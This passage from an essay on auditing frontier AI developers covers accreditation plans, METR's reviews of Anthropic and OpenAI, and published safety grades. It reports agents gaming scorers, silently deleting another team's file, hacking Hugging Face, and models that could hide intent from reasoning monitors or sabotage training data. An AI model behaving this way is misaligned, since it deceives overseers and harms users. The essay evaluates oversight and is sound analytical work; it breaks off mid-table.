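To raise the quality of auditors, the authors propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. Unaccredited specialists could still take limited roles, so the programme would not exclude academics. A nonprofit body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, would oversee the programme, and government would approve its standards. The body could repeat audits to check the work, and could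 fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could also pay more than a government agency to attract technical staff.

Auditors would also need legal protection. A developer could sue over an unfavourable report that caused its share price to fall, and a small audit firm might refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. The paper suggests protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but warns against leaving nobody liable when something goes wrong.

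### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments can hire well and act quickly enough, and partly because they want to spread power over AI. They also think an auditor with several clients could spread good practice, for instance by recognising in one company a weakness that another has already fixed. Government would supervise the auditors and could require an audit at a stated level before buying AI for hospitals or the military.

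The staffing figures in the paper's appendix weaken the argument about hiring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while two of the best-known private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, had roughly 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 employees respectively. But the UK institute's American counterpart had far fewer resources, and a new government could cut any public institute's budget.

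The argument about power is more convincing. A government may buy a developer's models for its armed forces while also regulating the company. If it were also the only auditor, it would have reasons to overlook a problem in a system it relied on, or to punish a company it disliked. Private auditors have their own reasons to be lenient, so the proposal depends heavily on the oversight body, without which it would be much like Illinois's approach.

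### Cost, capture and false comfort

The authors estimate, with great uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, while Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Industry groups object even to much less demanding audits. NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) asks the governor to veto the bill or strike out its audit clause, which the trade association had failed to persuade legislators to drop.

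Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies as large as those Illinois law covers. A Level 2 audit could cost about as much as the state's maximum penalty for a first violation, so a developer would save little by skipping the audit and paying the penalty.

The shortage of people is harder to solve. The paper estimates that only a few hundred specialists work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and developers can hire them away with better pay. If every developer asked for the highest level at once, auditors could not meet the demand. The paper warns that a rushed mandate would produce many cheap, shallow audits. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine staff from audit firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. This seems realistic for Levels 1 and 2 because there are so few developers to audit.

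A small field is also easy to capture, because the same few hundred people may work for a developer, then an audit firm, then the body that supervises audit firms, and come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable. The proposal would give outsiders significant representation on the oversight body's board, draw its funding from several sources and let several governments appoint and remove board members. The first two measures are practical, but the third would be slow because governments that compete over AI may not agree on who should judge their companies. The authors acknowledge they did not address the political difficulties of extending audits to countries such as China. A national body could start sooner and seek recognition abroad later.

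False comfort may be the most serious of the three problems. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor may therefore follow the best available method and still miss a new danger. The public may also expect too much of an audit. People have long believed that a clean audit of a company's accounts rules out fraud, although accountants promise much less. The label "independently audited" could mislead customers of AI companies in the same way.

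The levels and expiry dates are the paper's main answer. They would help insurers, regulators and large customers, who can learn what Level 1 means and ask for more. They would do less for ordinary users, who might take any numbered certificate as proof of safety. The paper's example conclusions would inform those users better. One reads, in part, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", which makes the limits of the work clear. An oversight body could require developers to quote such a sentence in full whenever they advertised an audit.

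Even a carefully worded finding would mislead if the model had recognised the test and hidden its abilities. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months from being able to scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, and a few months have since passed. Level 2 auditors use the model's internals to search for deliberate underperformance, but a Level 1 auditor sees mainly the model's answers and written reasoning, and a deceptive model could tailor both.

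## Outside reviews that developers have already allowed

Some developers have already let outsiders examine non-public evidence about their safety work. Brundage and colleagues call Level 1, the lowest of their four levels, the peak of current practice. Most of the detailed public reviews come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, three of whose staff helped write the Brundage paper. METR depends on developers much more for access than for money. They give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they normally charge for use, but it runs on donations. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, according to METR's *Updates*.

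### Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025, Anthropic argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for duties it might later add to its safety framework. It released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. Customers were already using both models, so neither review could have delayed a launch.

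METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of the report, including the passages it planned to redact. It also shared its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. The work lasted more than nine weeks, and both the report and METR's review went through several drafts.

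METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests and that training had not penalised it for writing down worrying thoughts. The second assumption matters because researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model penalised for revealing them may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. METR asked for details, which an outsider reading only the published version of the report would have had no reason to do. Anthropic then investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

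METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies, which is reassuring but very weak evidence. Because METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models, much of the review relied on the company's honesty.

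The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of their review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version raised 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 could in theory pursue misaligned aims without revealing them in its reasoning or in tests, though it thought this unlikely. It also complained that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. METR wrote that current systems might conceivably be able to do this if the company took no precautions.

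Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the withheld evidence about differences between models, and Anthropic did so. Such summaries take little effort and would also help with redactions under the state laws.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI allowed a much narrower review before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can download the model's weights and retrain it, and OpenAI cannot withdraw them. The company therefore retrained the model for biological, chemical and cyber attacks to see how dangerous it could become. Repeating this work would have been expensive, so OpenAI invited outside assessors to criticise its methods and results rather than run the tests again.

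According to METR (2025), one of these assessors, OpenAI shared an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a similarly retrained version of another model, o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that its staff could carry out within 14 business days and that would improve the tests or draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities. An earlier version of the guidelines for recommendations had also invited suggestions for reducing the risk. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

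METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered six urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of these and partly addressed the other. Two of the five concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the ProtocolQA result could have decided whether a new model was classified as dangerous. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test, which had overstated models' performance, and reran all the models. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to its retraining data so that the model could practise on similar problems.

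The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI treats it as dangerous under its framework. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR pressed further, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model better but could not check whether the measurements should have changed the decision to release it.

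In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and each published its findings. A rival developer has the expertise and computing power that many outside evaluators lack, and little reason to flatter. But it may hesitate to embarrass a company that is testing its models at the same time. The exchange was only an evaluation, since neither company examined the other's internal records or safety decisions.

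### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports, and METR has disagreed with them more sharply than it did with the pilot. METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February 2026 report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. It concluded that the evidence Anthropic presented did not support the claim of very low risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff about their use of the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended the original to readers, so that Anthropic's planned corrections would not hide the faults in the first version of the report.

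In the fullest review of 2026, which ran from August 12 to October 29, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied employee surveys, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal test results for released and unreleased models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

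METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The dispute with Anthropic was over how to describe nearly the same number. In its public August report, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up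 of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor hired only to check whether the public statement was true might well have approved it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a finding is useful even when nobody expects an immediate disaster, because developers set these thresholds to give themselves time to prepare.

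According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This compromise is reasonable, because details that speed up AI research could spread the danger under review. But the public has to take much of the assessment on trust, since other experts cannot check METR's estimate.

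### Who controls the published review

METR's contracts have given developers different powers over what it publishes.

| Review | Developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, October 2025 | Review and approval under a nondisclosure agreement | METR removed a reference to a confidential draft |
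| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, October 2026 | Could redact any part or veto publication | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Could redact non-public information | Extensive redactions, which METR disclosed |

The third of these was a lightweight review based only on Anthropic's internal report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed Anthropic's veto and wrote that they expected different terms in future. Anthropic did not use the veto, but if a developer blocked a review completely, the public might never find out that it existed.

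The November review had better terms, because METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Even if a review is heavily redacted, these disclosures give readers some idea of how much they cannot see.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, own no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. It presents this work partly as a way to honour the White House accord.

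Evaluators are also trying to agree on common terms so that none has to bargain alone. The AI Evaluator Forum launched its standard at an event that Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* advertised as the start of a network of independent organisations working in the public interest. The standard's rules on payment and disclosing conflicts would help a small evaluator refuse a bad contract, because it could point out that its competitors had promised to refuse the same terms. Evaluators that have not joined could still accept those terms.

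Developers also need to know that an evaluator can keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff discuss the most sensitive unreleased models only by codename. Even so, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but developers could cite such incidents as a reason to limit access.

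### What company frameworks promise

Companies' own commitments to outside review are mostly optional. According to Signal and Syntax, Anthropic updated its framework in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewer. This is better than letting managers choose the reviewer themselves, but the trust does not have to use this power.

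The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use third-party assessments to confirm safety claims, make tests more robust and add expertise they lack. It recommends these assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer. The EU's code of practice gives the companies that signed it less discretion.

### Testing by the British and American institutes

Governments test models through the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Both have agreements with developers to test models before release, sometimes in versions with fewer safeguards. Their staff can draw on classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which a private evaluator would struggle to obtain. Both bodies mainly test models, whereas reviewers like METR can also assess whether the company's reasoning is sound and whether its staff agree with it.

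The institutes publish only some of their results. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their reports after the models were out. Publishing after release lets developers fix problems before attackers read about them, but customers start using a model before they can see the results.

Britain set up its institute as a research body rather than a regulator, and CAISI's tests are voluntary, so neither institute acts as a licensing authority. But other parts of government might act on a bad result. After the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, a warning from CAISI may carry more weight than its formal powers suggest.

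The two institutes also belong to NAAIMES, an international network of ten members that issued guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The network wants governments and businesses to measure advanced AI in similar ways (NAAIMES, 2026). AISI, the British institute, expects this to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. The guidance concerns tests of AI systems rather than audits of companies, but it might eventually give auditors part of the technical standard that the Illinois law leaves undefined.

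### What the reviewers caught

The reviewers made their most useful discoveries by following up on particular claims, often ones that the company had made in good faith. They found errors in how Anthropic had counted, described or investigated its evidence, and gaps in how OpenAI justified its thresholds. Practical tests also found vulnerabilities that a company could have left out of an honest safety report because it believed its monitoring worked. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI with similar results.

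OpenAI also turned to METR after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days in total at OpenAI and took no payment from it, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers could therefore compare OpenAI's account with one by outside researchers who had seen some of the evidence.

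But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low in the pilot review and in its reviews of the February and August sections on automated research, though it found the argument imperfect each time. That conclusion may well be correct. We would also expect these results if reviewers can find mistakes in the evidence a company gives them but cannot easily discover evidence it leaves out.

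In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders are ready to "verify" safety. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that the science of measuring loss of control is very immature. The pilot report partly addresses the first objection, because Anthropic broke its argument into separate claims and METR graded 16 of them. This suggests that other developers could write their reports this way too. The report does not address the second objection, since METR and Anthropic could agree on every claim and both be wrong about what the tests measure.

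### Developers choose whether to be reviewed

These cases are a poor sample of the industry. METR's list of updates includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, as well as work at OpenAI. It includes no reviews devoted to Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon or xAI, although METR has worked with the first three on pilot risk assessments. Other evaluators may have examined those companies privately, but customers and legislators cannot learn much from private reviews.

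A developer is more likely to invite reviewers when it expects to do well, and it can steer them towards its stronger areas. Anthropic's pilot left out biological weapons, and OpenAI excluded the decision to release gpt-oss from METR's review. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. We should therefore not assume that a company nobody has reviewed is as careful as the ones that volunteered.

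The selection can also make the more open company look worse. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer is public because the company let METR look, while a rival with a much worse survey could have kept it private. Comparing developers by the number of errors outsiders have found would therefore mostly measure how many outsiders each one let in.

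## The AI Safety Index and other published grades

Published grades can cover companies that have never given an outside reviewer access, and they rate every company on the same scale. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose Summer 2026 edition rated nine companies in July. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, says in its short summary that it hopes the grades will create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. Other raters count how many promises a company has kept or measure how its models behave, and they sometimes rank the same companies differently.

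### How the institute makes a grade

The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company rewards people who report flaws in its models. They use company documents, research papers, press reports and the results of public safety tests. In April 2026 they also sent each company 35 questions about matters that companies rarely disclose, including any financial ties to their outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered in the past. On June 3 the institute stopped collecting evidence and sent the panel about 85 pages of grading sheets.

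Seven volunteer reviewers then graded the companies. Five are professors who work on AI, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The others are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The reviewers graded six broad domains rather than individual indicators. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

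The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3 points. For example, if only two reviewers graded a company's governance, and one gave it a B because it has a good whistleblowing policy while the other gave it a D because managers have punished people who spoke up, the company would get 2 points, or a C, in that domain.

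### Rebuilding Anthropic's score

The institute publishes overall scores to two decimal places but gives domain scores as letters, so outsiders can only approximate a company's overall score from its domain grades. Rounding explains why Anthropic's six domain grades average 2.55 while its published score is 2.66. Anthropic received a C+ (2.3) overall even though 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7), so the institute evidently rounds down. All nine companies have published scores above the average of their domain grades, as we would expect if the institute rounds domain scores down too.

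The last column of the table shows what Anthropic's rebuilt score of 2.55 would become if the institute dropped each domain in turn.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Anthropic's grade | Overall score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws | C+ (2.3) | 2.60 |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety test results, privacy, incidents, military use | B- (2.7) | 2.52 |
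| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures and limits risk, and who is responsible | B- (2.7) | 2.52 |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling much more capable AI | D+ (1.3) | 2.80 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and whistleblowing | B (3.0) | 2.46 |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, lobbying | B+ (3.3) | 2.40 |

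Dropping existential safety would raise Anthropic to a B-. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe might make that domain half of the total, which would lower Anthropic to 2.05, a C. Neither choice is obviously wrong. Weighting the domains equally is also a judgement about what matters.

The order of the leading companies is much more stable than their grades. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. The institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, but all three companies received a C+ in that domain, so only an extreme weighting of the domains could put OpenAI ahead overall.

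The ranking is fragile further down. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If one of five reviewers in a domain changed a company's grade from D to D+, its overall score would rise by 0.01, as much as the gap between these two. Without the domain on current harms, xAI would move from well behind both companies to roughly level with them.

### The results, and what has changed since 2024

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
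|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's fall shows how little a change in letter grade can mean. Its score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+ and is still listed as a C+ in one passage of the institute's report.

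The highest grade for existential safety was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. Reviewers thought even the leading companies had no credible plan for controlling the systems they hope to build. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development at certain danger levels. Some of these companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

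The first edition, published in November 2024, covered only six companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of past editions. Anthropic led with a C and Meta came last with an F, and both grades have since risen. But the grades do not measure progress on a fixed test, because the institute has added companies and changed indicators, and the panel's membership has changed. Reviewers may also expect more of a company whose models have become more dangerous, so a company could make the same effort every year and get a lower grade.

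Even the two latest editions differ, since the summer edition kept all 35 indicators from the winter one and added two to the current harms domain, covering serious incidents and military use. xAI failed that domain after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children. It had also stopped answering the survey. Its fall from a D to an F therefore probably reflects worse conduct, less disclosure and a harder test, and the published grades do not show how much each contributed.

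### How far the reviewers agree

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agree. A domain score of C could mean that all the reviewers gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The difference affects how much a reader should trust the grade. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone.

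In their comments, the reviewers disagreed on some points, such as whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation. Both views are reasonable, because a lack of reports can be treated as missing evidence or as weak evidence of good conduct.

The reviewers also seem to have applied some indicators unevenly. xAI and Mistral seek defence work, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have reversed earlier bans on military use. Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They criticised it for "questionable military engagements", although it refuses some uses, such as domestic surveillance. Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon had received a lot of press coverage, so reviewers had more to react to.

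On risk assessment, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic had no independent audit and a "minimal external footprint", which is hard to reconcile with the public record. By then METR had spent nine weeks examining Anthropic's sabotage report and had disputed part of a later one, though its reviews were not full audits. The comment is easier to defend if the reviewer meant only Anthropic's newest model, since the risk assessment domain concerns each company's current flagship.

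The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes grades less consistent. It says this freedom lets experts emphasise what matters most. That is a fair defence of expert judgement, but it does not justify leaving out how much the experts differ.

### Grading what companies disclose

The institute concedes that it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that describes its practices poorly, because the index relies mainly on what companies publish. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. The index does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they say so little about it. A company could therefore earn the top grade even if its most dangerous model were poorly protected.

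Disclosure counts twice toward the total, because it has its own domain and supplies most of the evidence for the other five. This especially affects Chinese companies, which publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with their regulators in other ways. To correct for this, the institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain. This creates another problem, since the institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to the rules they operate under rather than to their own efforts.

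Mistral made a different complaint. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises developers for releasing their model weights, which lets customers add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to the indicator on whether a company stops customers from training away its safeguards, because that is nearly impossible once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases its weights can still write a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Mistral had published neither, although it signed the EU's code of practice.

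One benefit of relying on disclosure is that the survey can prompt new disclosures. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing fitted with internal use of its models. It admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. This gap worries people who want auditors inside companies, and the public learned of it because the institute asked. But the most candid answer also gave reviewers something to criticise, so companies that are mainly trying to get a good grade have a reason to answer vaguely.

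### A grader with a cause

The institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share that concern. Two panel members, Russell and David Krueger, severely criticised the industry in statements the institute published with the results. A panel that expected less danger might have given every company a higher grade for existential safety.

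The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and leaves all the grading to them. It also asks them to use absolute standards instead of ranking companies against each other. These rules probably prevent favouritism towards any one company, but they don't make the index neutral about how dangerous AI is, because the institute chooses the domains, the indicators and the panel.

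The overlap between grading and campaigning is clearest in two of the ten indicators on information sharing. One rewards companies for answering the institute's survey. The other rewards them for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Supporting the ban is a policy position that a careful company could honestly reject.

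If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, these two could together move a company's overall score by only about 0.13 points. That is too little to affect the leaders but enough to change a grade near a boundary. xAI received an F, missing a D- by 0.05 points. With equal weighting, full marks for answering the survey could have added almost 0.07 points and raised its grade to a D-.

### Have the grades changed what companies do?

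There is very little evidence that published grades have changed companies' policies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute that publishes the AI Safety Index, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half of the companies now answer it, after little or no interest at first. Companies evidently care how they look, but Tegmark did not name a policy that any of them had changed, and he has an obvious interest in the index's success.

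Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is the most promising case of the index influencing a company, but regulation may also explain it. Reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and more evaluations. California began requiring published frameworks in January 2026, the EU was about to start enforcing its own rules, and the institute itself connects the industry's new frameworks with these deadlines. Meanwhile, the leading companies weakened their promises to pause even though the institute was grading them on such promises, so any pressure from the index was weaker than competitive pressure.

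The index gives each company specific recommendations, which could be used to test its influence better. For example, it advised OpenAI to stop letting company leaders override the internal safety advisory group. If OpenAI made that change without being legally required to, and its staff said the grade had prompted it, that would be good evidence of the index's influence.

Grades might also work indirectly, by giving campaigners and journalists information they can use. An older index scores technology companies on how well they respect users' rights. A researcher reviewed the index's internal documents, interviewed people at companies and campaign groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information. Evidence on whether published grades change conduct is stronger in other industries, such as restaurants and nursing homes.

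### Gray Swan's test of cheating

The AI security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker rates models by their behavior, and Gray Swan's researchers run new models through 17 sets of tests. One set covers 20 models and measures how often they cheat when working as agents, carrying out computer tasks on their own.

In the test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and the testers repeat each version of a scenario five times. A model cheats if it tampers with the software that scores its work, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished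 without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error for individual models are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to plausibly be due to error.

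Models from the same company can cheat at very different rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times the rate for Opus 5.5. A business choosing an agent would learn much more from these figures than from the companies' overall grades.

The ranking also depends on which behaviour the testers measure. When they hid malicious instructions in material an agent read, Google's newest models were among the hardest to fool. For a buyer whose agent will read emails from strangers, that result matters at least as much as the results on cheating.

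Gray Swan keeps its test questions private. This makes the scores harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests or judging whether a scenario was fair. A model might also recognise that a test workplace is simulated and behave better there than it would for a customer.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it rates. According to Faisal, it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings that they can cite when they release a model. Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan co-founder, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models came out best on cheating. This is a good reason for someone without such ties to repeat a sample of the tests, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

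### Scoring promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, took a third approach, checking companies against their own promises. Sixteen companies had signed eight voluntary commitments that the White House drew up in 2023. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

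OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged about 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores are easier to check than the institute's grades because the researchers published the reason and evidence for every answer. Two of them scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers before the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so 75.6% is decent but not impressive. This suggests that the institute's reviewers, who make much broader judgements, may differ quite a lot.

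Simple questions can still produce strange results. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated images and audio, but only eight made models that produce them. The other eight passed because they had nothing to mark. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them, because the commitment to protect children was too vague to support a stricter test.

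Wang and colleagues stress that a score of zero does not prove a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and some secrecy about security is justified. But while no company earned full marks on weight security, for each question at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

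### Ratings of frameworks and transparency

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It assesses how a company looks for risks, whether it sets measurable limits, what it does when a model reaches them, and who is responsible. These details are much closer to what an auditor would need to know than an overall safety grade is.

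The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own domain on frameworks, though the institute's panel decides the grades. Because the two ratings share most of their indicators and evidence, their agreement about a company is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower in a different way, because it grades developers only on what they disclose. Its 100 questions cover topics including the data and computing power behind a model, its risks and how people use it. A company with a dangerous model could score well if it described the model honestly.

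### Where the rankings disagree

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, frameworks only | White House promises kept | Runs in which agents cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
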